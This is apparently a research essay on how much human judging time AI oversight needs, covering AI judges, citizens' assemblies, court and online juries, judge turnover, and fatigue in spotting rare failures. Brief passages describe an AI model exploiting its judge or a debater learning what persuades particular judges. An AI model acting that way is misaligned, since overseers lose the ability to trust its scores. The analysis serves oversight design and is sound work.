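Asking the same model repeatedly is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between votes from one model. For the smallest model tested, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The eight votes in the maths experiment therefore smoothed out random variation in the judge but could not correct its fixed weaknesses.

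Errors that AI judges share can also make a weak result look strong. In simulated comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, treating every AI vote as independent gave a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each item was counted once.

People judge more independently of one another than AI models do. Kohli, who ran the nine-model study, used questions that 100 people had also answered, and estimated that ten of those people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between the models on the same questions. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and they were deciding what follows from a short text, not judging a debate. Still, it suggests that a few human verdicts can add information that another dozen AI verdicts would not.

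### Checking the AI judges

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team argue for AI judges in a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They call fast human judgment "hopelessly impractical" for long tasks, because a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 52 hours to read. They think people should design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the method, while current AI systems judge the next generation.

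Most of this is convincing for training. A model may need scores on millions of attempts, and no realistic number of lay judges could read them. But auditing has the same problem of length, since checking 3,000 such attempts in full would take 156,000 hours. Lay auditors would have to rely on short debates instead, and would then depend on the critic to point out the important flaws.

The remaining human work grows with the number of model versions and kinds of task, rather than the number of decisions. If 15 lay judges label each of 200 answers, one check of an AI judge takes 550 hours of human time. For a system that makes millions of decisions, that is far less time than reviewing every decision, even if people repeat the check for every major version. The check is enough to measure average accuracy and to notice when a model has begun to exploit its judge on a large scale.

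Comparing an AI judge's verdicts with those of lay judges is not enough to find mistakes that the AI learned from people. If most lay judges accept a certain bad argument, an AI judge trained on their verdicts will accept it too, and the comparison will show agreement. Finding such mistakes takes questions with known answers, or reviewers who know more than the lay judges did.

An AI judge also doesn't reduce the number of cases people must check to prove that failures are very rare. To show that the judge lets through a failure in fewer than one in a million decisions, people would still need to check three million cases and find no such failures. Sampling riskier cases more often could reduce that number, but only if the monitor that ranks the cases can spot failures that the judge misses.

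## What citizens' assemblies can supply

Even with sampling and AI judges, people have to judge some cases, and a single audit can take hundreds of hours. Citizens' assemblies are an obvious possible source of that time, because they already bring ordinary people together for days. The national assemblies described below each used between 8,000 and 23,000 hours of their members' time. Members spent most of those hours learning about and discussing one issue, and the total cost per hour was far higher than what members were paid.

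### How organisers convene an assembly

An assembly begins with random invitations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report in the OECD's study that organisers usually contact at least 2,000 people in a small community and up to around 30,000 for a national assembly. Go Vocal, a company that sells software for public consultation, puts the average response rate at 3% to 10%, so 30,000 invitations might produce between 900 and 3,000 volunteers.

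France recruited by telephone for its 2022–2023 citizens' convention on the end of life. A polling firm started from 100,000 randomly generated mobile numbers and took seven weeks to recruit 185 people, according to Bilhac's report to the French Senate, *L'activité du Conseil économique social et environnemental consacrée à la participation citoyenne* (2023).

Courts can compel jurors to attend, but organisers of citizens' assemblies rely on volunteers, who differ from the population. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) explains why a simple lottery among the volunteers would carry that difference into the assembly. Suppose 18% of the public is not very concerned about climate change, but only 5% of 1,000 volunteers are. A simple lottery for 100 seats would pick about five such people. Organisers therefore set quotas, in this case 16 to 20 seats for people who are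 not very concerned, and choose at random among the possible groups that meet every quota.

This gives each of the 50 unconcerned volunteers on average a 32% to 40% chance of a seat, while each of the other 950 has less than 9%. Quotas also correct only for what organisers measure, usually age, gender, place, and income or education. An assembly on AI could match the census on all of these and still consist of people unusually willing to spend their weekends discussing AI.

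Members first learn about the issue from experts, who give talks and answer questions. They may also receive a briefing of 50 to 200 pages, though nobody expects every member to read all of it. They then weigh the options in small groups led by trained facilitators. Finally, they draft recommendations and vote on them. A common rule of thumb is that about 80% of members should be able to accept a recommendation, though assemblies often decide by simple majority.

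Recruitment takes three to eight weeks. In about half of the cases for which the OECD has data, organisers also needed at least 12 weeks to prepare materials and agendas, which they can do while recruiting. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė say the whole process usually takes six to seven months from the start of recruitment to the last meeting.

### Size, length and cost

The best-known recent example is the French climate convention, which President Macron announced in April 2019. Its 150 members met for seven working sessions and delivered 149 proposals in June 2020 (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, 2020). France's later convention on the end of life held nine sessions in about four months. In Ireland, parliament set up the Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use in February 2023. It brought together 99 members of the public and a chairperson for six weekends, and published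 36 recommendations in January 2024 (Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use, 2024).

The table compares these with the averages in the OECD's data. It counts each weekend as two seven-hour days because the French sessions ran from Friday afternoon to Sunday afternoon.

| Body | Members | Meetings | Time taken | Cost | Members' hours | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French climate convention | 150 | 7 weekends | 14 months | €5.97 million | 14,700 | €406 |
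| French end-of-life convention | 185 | 9 weekends | 5 months | €4.7 million | 23,300 | €202 |
| Irish drugs assembly | 99 | 6 weekends | 11 months | €1.64 million | 8,300 | €197 |
| Average citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days | 47 weeks | €1.82 million | 11,800 | €154 |
| Average citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 days | 5 weeks | €67,000 | 980 | €68 |

The times for the three real cases end with the report. The first starts at the announcement, the second at the first draw of phone numbers, and the third at parliament's decision. The average times cover only the period between the first and last meetings. They come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, and the average costs come from *Key trends*, also by Česnulaitytė. The last two hourly figures are rough because only six processes in the data counted as full citizens' assemblies, and costs were available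 for fewer processes than lengths were.

Little of the money spent on the French climate convention went to its members. The government itemised the costs in its reply to a 2023 parliamentary question, Sitzenstuhl's *Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*. Facilitation took 35% of the budget, while members' allowances, set at €86 a day plus compensation for lost earnings, took 8%. Choosing the members by lottery cost about €1,900 per member. The budget also covers follow-up work until February 2021, so the hourly cost looks somewhat higher than it was.

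Ireland's assembly was much cheaper in total. According to a parliamentary answer on drugsandalcohol.ie, the prime minister's department spent about €628,000 on staff and €1.01 million on everything else. But its members also met for less time, so an hour cost about the same as in the end-of-life convention.

Assemblies also use a lot of other people's time. On each day of the end-of-life convention, about 50 staff from the host council and 22 outside facilitators, coaches and illustrators worked, or roughly two people for every five members. Most of them would count towards the overhead o in the formula for judging hours.

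Permanent bodies avoid some of the work of starting afresh, but the existing ones meet rarely. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a council of 24 people serves for a year and a half. It mainly sets the agenda and sets up a separate citizens' panel for each issue. The Toronto Planning Review Panel gave 28 residents four days of training, then held 11 full-day meetings between 2015 and 2017, or about 2,200 hours of work in total. Madrid's City Observatory had 49 members who met for eight days over a year, or about 2,700 hours in total.

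The OECD counted 716 deliberative processes of all kinds in its member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. At the average length of 3.7 days, participants spent about two million hours on them over 44 years. The pace has increased, and 148 of the processes took place between 2021 and 2023. If these were of average size and length, they supplied about 140,000 hours a year. Having one lay judge spend 11 minutes on each of a million AI decisions would take more than that, about 183,000 hours.

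The number of permanent or regularly recurring bodies also grew from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023, according to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) aims to hold a national convention every 18 months. CESE (2026) announced the latest, on public finances, in September 2026.

### From assembly hours to judgments

An assembly of 100 people meeting for 40 hours would supply 4,000 hours of members' time. If they spent all of it judging short AI debates at 11 minutes each, they could make about 21,800 judgments, enough for about 1,800 verdicts with 12 judges on each question.

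No assembly could spend all its time this way. The Toronto panel spent four of its 15 days on training. At the end-of-life convention, members spent the first two of the nine sessions getting to know the subject and each other, the next four deliberating, and the last three reconciling and presenting the results. The table applies these proportions to the 4,000 hours, at an assumed cost of €200 an hour, which is close to the French end-of-life and Irish figures.

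| Time available for judging | Hours left | Judgments | Verdicts by 12 judges | Cost per judging hour | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4,000 | 21,800 | 1,800 | €200 | €440 |
| What remains after training, as in Toronto | 2,930 | 16,000 | 1,330 | €273 | €600 |
| The last third, as in the end-of-life convention | 1,330 | 7,300 | 610 | €600 | €1,320 |

Even the last row is a high estimate, because members spent much of those final sessions drafting and amending text. The Irish assembly reports more than 15 hours of questions to speakers and a total of almost 250 hours of roundtable discussion across all tables. If members sat in groups of about seven, each member had around 18 hours of discussion, or a fifth of the meeting time.

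Real assemblies reach far fewer decisions than the table suggests. The Irish assembly produced one recommendation for every 230 hours of its members' time, and the French climate convention one proposal for every 99 hours. At those rates, 4,000 hours would yield between 17 and 40 recommendations, compared with 1,800 verdicts.

The extra time may help little with narrow questions of fact. Assemblies pay facilitators to run discussions, but discussion did not clearly make lay judges more accurate in the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues. A scheme that only needed people to read a debate and vote could do without the hotels and most of the facilitators, which would save much of the €200.

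A recommendation can, however, apply to any number of cases. If an assembly spends 230 hours on a rule and an AI system follows it in a million decisions, that is less than a second of human time per decision. An assembly can cover far more decisions in the same hours by working on rules than by reviewing individual outputs, provided that somebody checks whether the system follows the rules.

More hours won't necessarily settle a question of values, either. The Irish assembly decided by a single vote whether to recommend legalising cannabis, so a different draw of 99 people could easily have reached the opposite result.

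### Public forums on AI

AI companies have begun to ask groups of the public for advice. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, Meta's Community Forums, OpenAI's Democratic inputs to AI grant programme, and Google DeepMind's STELA project. It describes these as experiments in making decisions about policy or alignment, which is different from reviewing a system's answers one by one.

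In Anthropic's project, a group that roughly matched the US population proposed general principles for an AI system to follow and rated each other's proposals. Anthropic decided how to use them. It removed duplicates, slightly reworded the rest and used them to train a research model. It later used one of the principles to train a model that it released.

How much such a forum matters depends on who makes the final decision. Ovadya and colleagues grade this on a scale from 0 to 5, using rules on how far AI systems may try to persuade people as an example. At level 0, the company writes the rules. At level 1, a public process makes recommendations that the company interprets as it likes. At level 2, the public process writes the rules, and they take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3, the company can't veto them. At level 4, it also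 commits to starting a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model. At level 5, the public process controls when and how such decisions are made.

Higher levels need more human time, and at less convenient moments. A company at level 1 can hold one forum whenever it chooses, but at level 4 each new model could require another. If every process took the usual six to seven months and models came out more often than that, the company would have to delay releases, run several processes at once, or reuse rules that members wrote for an older model.

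Governments used lay panels to assess new technology long before the AI forums. Consensus conferences typically bring 16 people together for four days. The OECD recorded 19, many in Denmark, mostly on technology, the environment and health. Like the AI forums, they produced recommendations. None of these bodies is a precedent for an assembly that reviews a continuous stream of AI outputs.

### Which questions suit an assembly

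One view is that assemblies should handle questions about AI that allow time for deliberation, and leave urgent ones to others. An assembly would decide what society values and how much risk it will accept. It could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because this requires speed and expertise and because sharing the technical details with a large group could be dangerous.

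The figures support this on speed. Even the end-of-life convention, the fastest of the three national cases, took five months from the first draw to the report. A shorter citizens' panel still takes weeks to recruit and prepare before its first meeting.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a list from the Kettering Foundation, an American research organisation, of issues unsuitable for public deliberation. It includes issues that need an immediate response, are purely technical, or need only a yes or no. The questions put to a debate judge usually have only two possible answers, and many are also technical. By these criteria, judging debates would be a poor use of an assembly even if there were no hurry.

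An assembly would be better used to decide how low an AI system's failure rate should be. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as many hours of auditing as ruling out 1 in 1,000. Experts can calculate those hours, but they can't say whether the extra safety is worth the labour or who should bear the remaining failures. An assembly could spend several weekends on those questions, and its answers would apply to every later audit.

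The line between values and technical matters is less clear in the other tasks. To judge whether a company acted reasonably in an incident, members would need to know what its engineers could have known at the time, so they would depend on experts' accounts. Limits that an assembly sets in advance might not fit an unforeseen emergency.

Antoine Vergne goes further in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, arguing that elections and legislatures are too slow for AI and that standing assemblies chosen by lot could match its pace because each panel can reconvene quickly. Several juries would work in parallel on safety, the economy, rights and global issues, and another would resolve conflicts between them. Members would use open-source language models to translate expert evidence, find counterarguments and run simulations.

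Vergne's main evidence is weak support for the claim about speed. The French climate convention showed that ordinary people can work through a complex subject, but it took eight months, and its first meeting came just over five months after it was announced. The existing permanent bodies don't show much speed either, as Toronto's panel met only about once every nine and a half weeks.

A standing body could meet more often. Suppose each of Vergne's five juries had 28 members, like Toronto's panel, and met for one full day a week. Together they would supply about 51,000 hours a year, enough for 23,000 verdicts by panels of 12 if they did nothing else. At €200 an hour, this would cost about €10 million a year. Members would have to give up 52 days a year, nearly three times as many as in an average citizens' assembly.

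That would supply a substantial number of judgments, but a case that came up the day after a meeting would still wait almost a week. Adding juries lets them handle more cases but doesn't help any one jury learn faster. Language models might speed up the learning, but the juries would then rely on AI for their understanding of AI, and a model that left out an important objection could mislead all five at once. Vergne wants citizens to be able to audit these assistants, which would take more of their time.

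Standing juries could handle policy questions as they arise over weeks or months, such as whether a company may release a certain kind of model. If a system needed an answer within minutes, jury members would have to be on call instead of meeting on fixed days.

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, accepts that they take time but suggests that this may be an advantage, because deliberation could slow decisions about AI just enough to make them legitimate and to take safety into account. This works only if someone can make developers wait. If a company releases its model two months after an assembly begins and the assembly reports in month seven, the members will be judging a decision that already affects millions of people.

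## Small juries, rotation and turnover

A citizens' assembly spends most of its hours on learning and drafting. A small jury that answers one narrow question and then disbands could spend far more of its time judging. Courts already find hundreds of thousands of jurors a year this way, so enough people seem to be available for the hours needed. It is harder to train people who soon leave, and two small panels given the same question often disagree.

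### Checking decisions instead of making laws

Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022) that people chosen by lot are better at checking particular decisions than at making laws. Lawmakers have to weigh each law against other demands on the same money and attention, which takes years to learn. Lawmakers chosen by lot who served that long would form factions and build careers, and lobbyists could court them like any other politician. If they served only briefly, they would depend on whoever set the agenda and briefed them.

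Bagg proposes citizen oversight juries instead. Service would be compulsory and last a few days or weeks at most. Jurors would hear two openly opposed sides and apply a standard fixed in advance to a yes-or-no question, such as whether officials who approved a merger had favoured a company over the public interest. Because the two sides would supply the information, jurors would need little training and would depend less on a supposedly neutral facilitator.

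The lottery protects against capture, Bagg's term for powerful interests bending public decisions to their own advantage. Nobody can influence who gets picked, and jurors have no career in government that a future employer could reward.

Someone could still bribe or threaten a juror. Bagg replies that bribes and threats are easier to police than the hint of a well-paid job, and that courts already protect jurors with anonymity and monitoring after the trial. He also argues that critics exaggerate the trouble jurors have following expert evidence. The objection he takes most seriously is that another body with the power to block decisions would obstruct reform.

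A citizen oversight jury works much like a debate between AI systems, with two advocates, one narrow question and a lay verdict. But Bagg's argument relies on the two sides having opposed interests. In an AI debate, the same developer usually trains both debaters, so neither has an obvious reason to raise a problem that would embarrass the developer. For the two sides to have opposed interests, an outside group would have to control one of the debaters, or at least be able to add its own arguments. The debate experiments also give some reason to doubt Bagg's confidence about expert evidence, because lay judges were right only 58% to 70% of the time on some factual questions.

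### Large juries that choose between options

*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (October 2025) proposes a broader task for juries. Elected legislators would put forward competing bills and candidates for office, and short-lived juries of about 500 to 1,000 people would choose among them. The paper compares making these choices to judging a film, which most people can do without being able to make one.

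One reader of the blog where the draft appeared asked whether legislators could keep popular ideas from ever reaching a jury. The author answered that any legislator could propose a bill, so a popular idea would need only one legislator's support. Another reader distrusted the moderators who would run the discussions. The author would let juries help choose and remove the moderators, and would drop group discussion if bias persisted. A third reader objected that experts had no right to write rules that bind the jurors. The author replied that a jury should choose the system of government too, but that experts could still design the options.

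The reader who distrusted the moderators also thought even emergency laws could go through a jury. The author disagreed because selecting, gathering and informing jurors could take longer than an emergency allows, so the legislature would keep emergency powers under the proposal.

The objection about legislators is stronger for AI companies. A company that decides which cases reach a jury can avoid embarrassing verdicts without influencing any jurors. To avoid this problem in government decisions, Bagg suggests that outside groups could appeal, or that review could start automatically when a decision passes a threshold, such as a certain contract value.

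Juries of this size also take many hours. If 500 people met for one seven-hour day, one choice would take 3,500 hours. At 11 minutes per judgment, panels of 12 could reach about 1,600 verdicts with the same number of hours.

### What courts get from compulsory service

Court juries are the largest working example of small panels drawn by lot. *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts* (2023), a report from the National Center for State Courts, estimates that US state courts held 125,222 jury trials in 2019.

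Oregon publishes unusually full jury figures. *Jury Data Overview* (Harvis, 2026) reports that the state's courts summoned 829,744 people in 2025. The courts disqualified, deferred or excused 36% of them, 29% never responded, and the post office could not deliver 7% of the summonses. That left 227,786 eligible people, of whom 105,274 reported for at least one day. This was about 13% of those summoned, though some of the others were willing to serve and the courts didn't need them.

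Jurors served 1.68 days on average. Assuming seven-hour days, they served about 1.2 million hours in total in one year, including waiting time. Participants in all the deliberative processes the OECD has counted spent only about two million hours in total over 44 years.

Courts pay jurors little for their time. Oregon pays $10 a day for the first two days and $25 a day after that. The $10 is less than a tenth of a day's earnings at the minimum wage.

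Federal courts pay jurors $50 a day. In the 2025 financial year, fees and expenses for trial jurors came to $31.1 million for 264,660 days of attendance, according to U.S. Courts' *Fees of Jurors and Commissioners*. That is $118 a day, or about $17 an hour, compared with roughly €200 an hour for a national citizens' assembly. But the assembly figure includes facilitators and staff, while the court figure leaves out judges, lawyers and buildings.

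Much of the time people spend on jury service goes unused. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—National Petit Juror Service* shows that only 55% of the days people spent at court belonged to those selected for a jury or already serving. On average, 54 people came to court for each jury chosen. Lawyers and judges rejected 38% of those present, and another 40% were neither chosen nor rejected. Counting only the useful days, an hour cost about $30. In the formula for judging hours, waiting and rejection add an overhead o of about 0.8.

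State courts waste even more. *Performance Measures for Jury Operations* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2023) reports a survey of local courts, which on average used only a quarter of the qualified jurors available to them. The courts told a third not to come, and nearly a quarter of those who did come were never sent to a courtroom. The courts also called up panels more than twice as large as they needed. Trials are often called off at the last minute because the parties settle. Lay judges could read an AI debate at home when they are free, so a lay judging scheme should lose much less time this way.

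Federal grand juries are closer to a standing panel. They decide whether the government has enough evidence to bring a case to trial, and they met 6,350 times in 2025. About 20 jurors attended each session, which lasted four hours on average. That comes to roughly 500,000 juror-hours, at about $28 an hour in fees and expenses. But grand jurors hear only the government's evidence, so their task is more like judging the advice of a single AI than judging a debate.

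Requiring people to serve on juries works better in some places than in others. The share of Oregonians who ignored a summons ranged from 7% in two rural counties to 51% in another. In Massachusetts it was 2.4% in the 2015 financial year, according to the Massachusetts Office of Jury Commissioner's *Trial & Grand Jurors Summoned for Dates in Fiscal Year 2015*. NCSC reports that the average share who failed to respond or appear across American state courts rose from 9% in a 2007 survey to 16% in 2022.

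The share of people called for jury service who didn't turn up rose more sharply in New Zealand, from 13% in 2019 to 31.5% in 2025. Mathias reports in *A third of people called for jury service last year didn’t show* that they risk a fine of up to $1,000, but that the government has collected none in five years. Jurors get $31 per half day, a rate that has not changed since 2004. One man took two weeks of annual leave to serve and received $310.

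A jury system can be slow even with enough jurors. England and Wales had a backlog of 78,000 court cases when the government announced plans to restrict jury trials, according to YouGov's *Jury service leaves Britons with positive opinion of justice system*.

### Sixteen million cases on Taobao

Online juries can be much quicker. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, has let users settle disputes between buyers and sellers since 2012. Its jurors also judge conduct such as abusive reviews. Kwan, Yang and Zhang report in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms* that the jurors had completed 16 million cases and cast more than 100 million votes by the end of 2018.

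Jurors are volunteers who have used the site for at least a year and have a good credit history. They train and pass an exam for each type of case. The software then sends them cases at random, and they read each side's evidence and vote without seeing the other votes. They earn points but no money for every case, whether or not they agree with the majority.

Kwan and colleagues studied 618,329 disputes over purchases between June 2016 and February 2018. For part of that time, the first side to reach seven votes won, so a panel had between seven and 13 members. The median case under this rule took 73 minutes, compared with three to four days for Taobao's customer service. When a side needed 16 votes to win, the median rose to 22 hours.

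The median juror decided three cases, while the most active 1% cast more than 70% of the votes. These roughly 1,560 people averaged at least 2,800 votes each, so the same experienced volunteers kept reappearing on the small, temporary panels.

Taobao shows that users can settle simple disputes quickly and in huge numbers, but their accuracy is unknown because there was no independent record of who deserved to win. *Self-Regulatory ODR in China’s e-Commerce Market* also identifies transparency, data privacy and legal accountability as challenges for the system.

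### How many people to invite

Suppose an AI company wants 3,000 verdicts a year from panels of 12, at 11 minutes per judgment. That takes 6,600 hours. If each person serves for 20 hours, the company needs 330 people. The number of invitations is:

invitations = hours needed / (hours per person × share who accept × share who stay)

If 5% accept and 10% of those drop out before serving, the company must invite about 7,300 people. Real rates change the number a great deal:

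| Source of judges | Share who accept or report | Share who then drop out | Invitations for 330 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 5% | 10% | 7,300 |
| Assembly volunteers, low response | 3% | 10% (assumed) | 12,200 |
| Assembly volunteers, high response | 10% | 10% (assumed) | 3,700 |
| Volunteers who drop out as on Taobao | 5% (assumed) | 60% | 16,500 |
| Oregon courts, 2025 | 13% | already counted | 2,600 |
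| Massachusetts courts, 2015 | 24% | already counted | 1,400 |

The Taobao row uses the 4.3 million people who had registered as jurors by the end of 2018. Only 1.7 million of them had ever voted, so about 60% had not. Some of those may have failed the exam or never taken it. Signing up on a website also takes much less commitment than accepting an invitation to a paid panel, so 60% is probably too high for most schemes.

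The court rows, like the others, assume that people serve for 20 hours. If they served for Oregon's average of 1.68 days, or about 12 hours, the company would need 560 people and 4,400 summonses. Only a government could use these rates, because a private company can't summon anyone.

Balancing the panel takes even more invitations, because organisers must contact enough people to fill the places for the group least willing to take part. In the example from Flanigan and colleagues, people who were not very concerned about climate change made up 18% of the public but only 5% of volunteers. A balanced group of 330 needs 59 of them, which takes nearly 1,200 volunteers. The number of invitations therefore rises 3.6-fold, from 7,300 to 26,400.

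### What turnover costs

The figure of 330 people assumes that they spend all 20 hours judging. If each new judge trains for c hours and then judges for s hours, the share of time lost is:

share lost = c / (c + s)

If each person trains for four hours and then judges for 16, training takes up a fifth of their time, so the company needs about 413 people instead of 330. In the formula for judging hours, the overhead o is 0.25 because it is training time divided by judging time (c/s), not by total time.

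| Training per judge | 8 hours of judging | 16 hours | 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% lost | 6% | 1% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 hours | 71% | 56% | 20% |

Narrow questions help mainly by keeping training short. The Toronto planning panel, which advised on a whole city's development, spent 27% of its days on training. Users who join juries on the Chinese delivery platform Meituan take an entry test of five mock cases, according to The Living Library's *Eat, Click, Judge*. Five practice debates at 11 minutes each would take under an hour.

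People who leave early increase the share of time lost to training, because s, the hours of judging per person, has to be averaged over everyone who trained. If a tenth of the judges left right after their four hours of training, the average would fall from 16 hours of judging to 14.4, and the share lost would rise from 20% to 22%. If 60% left at that point, it would be 38%. A short test before the main training could reduce this loss, since people who were going to leave anyway might do so then.

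On a standing panel, turnover determines how long members serve. If a tenth leave each month, members stay for ten months on average. At eight hours a month, each supplies 80 hours, and another four hours of training takes up only 5% of their total time. If a fifth leave each month, training takes up 9%.

Training could also reduce the number of judges a panel needs. By the earlier calculation, a panel needs about 27 independent judges to reach 95% accuracy if each is right 65% of the time, but only about 21 if each is right 67% of the time. Four hours of training that raised accuracy by those two points would therefore save slightly more time than it used. Whether training improves debate judges even that much is an open question.

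### Ordinary people or experienced judges

Longer service saves on training, and judges may also improve with practice. On Taobao, jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely than buyers to vote for the seller in the same case. Among jurors with no experience, the gap was as large as 23 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues found that this gap shrank by 95% by the time a juror reached the median level of experience in their data. If the median was taken across votes, that level is more than 10,000 cases, far more than anyone could judge in a short term of service.

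Adding jurors did little to make up for inexperience. In simulations, raising the number of votes needed to win from seven to 16 reduced the number of cases decided by this bias by only 4% to 17%, while the time to reach a verdict could double. Recruiting many new jurors could make the problem worse, because beginners took the places of experienced jurors. Overall, the bias changed at most 2% of outcomes.

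But long service can make judges less independent. Those who depend on the work for income or status could lose it if the organiser stops inviting them. Long-serving judges also get to know the people who run the scheme and come to share their assumptions. Bagg's case for the lottery depends on jurors leaving before this happens. Someone who wanted to influence Taobao's verdicts could concentrate on the most active 1% of its jurors.

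An AI debater that trains against the same judges for months could also learn what persuades those particular people, without anyone bribing them. Rotating the judges would make that knowledge less useful, but it wouldn't protect against arguments that mislead most people, since the replacements would be misled too.

Court systems mostly accept the drawbacks of inexperienced jurors. In England and Wales, 92% of the 397,256 people who did jury service in 2024 and 2025 finished within two weeks, and only 0.7% served for more than six, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Sackman 2026, *Juries*). Jurors there may sit on more than one case during their service.

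A scheme for judging AI could mix experienced and new jurors. Kwan and colleagues simulated a rule that sends a case to experienced jurors if the first few votes are close, and to beginners if they are lopsided. This reduced the effect of bias by at least 40% and gave new jurors more to do. The organisers could also cap the number of cases per person and replace part of the panel each month, so that some jurors were always experienced but nobody stayed for years. The cap would have to be firm, because Taobao's experience suggests that a few enthusiasts will otherwise do most of the work.

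### How often two panels disagree

Short service also means a different group decides each case, so the verdict depends partly on who is selected. Suppose 60% of the public would vote for answer A after reading a debate. A randomly selected panel of 11 has a 75% chance of choosing A by majority vote. The chance that two such panels disagree is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 37%.

| Public's vote after reading the debate | Panels of 3 | Panels of 11 | Panels of 101 | Panels of 501 |
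|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% to 48% | 50% disagree | 49% | 45% | 30% |
| 60% to 40% | 46% | 37% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 80% to 20% | 19% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The juries of 500 to 1,000 in the 2025 proposal would therefore almost always reach the same verdict on a question that splits the public 60–40, but would often disagree if the public were almost evenly split. Small panels give consistent verdicts only when a large majority of the public agrees. Even consistent verdicts can be wrong, because 80% of the public can be mistaken about a fact.

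Taobao's voting rule could reduce the hours spent on easy cases. If jurors vote independently, the first side to reach seven votes is always the side that would have won a full panel of 13. On a question that splits the public 80–20, reaching seven takes 8.7 votes on average, a third fewer than 13. On a 60–40 question, it takes 10.7. The organisers could use the time saved for a second, larger panel on the closest cases.

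Changing who sits on a panel can change its verdicts. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built an AI model that predicts how each person in a dataset would label online comments, and let practitioners choose the mix of people on a simulated jury. The diverse juries they chose changed 14% of the classifications. Because practitioners picked these mixes deliberately, the figure doesn't measure the effect of a random draw. But it suggests that a lottery without quotas would leave some verdicts to chance, particularly on questions where social groups tend to disagree.

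Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, brought the same online juries back to judge similar cases, and changed the members' pseudonyms so that they didn't realise they had worked together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened whatever opinion most members held at the start. Combining members' views without discussion made the verdicts less consistent.

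That experiment compared a jury only with itself. If discussion strengthens the initial majority, two juries that happen to start on opposite sides could each become more certain and move further apart. A near-unanimous vote after discussion is then weaker evidence of what the public would think than the same vote before it. Recording each juror's vote before discussion would show how evenly the jury was split and whether the case should go to a second jury.

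## Fatigue and limited engagement

Drawing judges by lot can supply enough hours, but those hours are not equally useful. People notice less as they tire, overlook rare problems, and sometimes hardly try. The formula for judging hours does not account for these effects.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second, and report whenever it skipped a step. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements.

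In the two-hour watches, people missed far more skips after the first half hour, and they kept missing them for the rest of the watch. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe a steep drop in the first 30 minutes and a slower decline after that. A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version, people got a phone call after an hour asking them to try harder, and they immediately did better. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute this improvement to the interruption, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling people how well they were doing also helped.

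Klein and Feltmate summarise a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions. On average, people's ability to tell a signal from other events fell by about 0.7 standard deviations from the start to the end of a watch, a medium to large effect.

Researchers still disagree about why people report fewer signals. People may have become worse at recognising them, more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or less likely to look at all. If tired lay judges are only reluctant to object, organisers can treat "not sure" as a reason to look again, but if the judges have stopped reading, their answers are useless.

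Judging a debate is also more varied than watching a dial. A judge has to read, compare two arguments and often write a reason, and this variety may hold attention for longer than half an hour. The debate experiments were too short to show how much longer. Approving or rejecting an AI agent's actions one after another is much closer to Mackworth's test.

### Rare failures are easier to miss

People also miss things because they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% of them did.

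Experts do little better. Radiologists miss up to 30% of targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

Missed failures would make audits of AI systems take longer. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean cases if judges catch every failure. If they miss 7% of failures, it takes about 3,200 cases, or 590 hours at 11 minutes each. If they miss 30%, it takes about 4,300 cases, or 790 hours. The real miss rate could be even higher, because a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is a tenth of the lowest rate in Wolfe's experiment.

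Telling judges after each case whether they were right might not help. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that such feedback can increase misses, because it teaches people that there is usually nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes make the opposite mistake and start to include milder examples as clear ones become rare. A lay judge who has seen no serious failure for days might begin to flag harmless answers, and even a small rise in false alarms can ruin an audit for rare failures.

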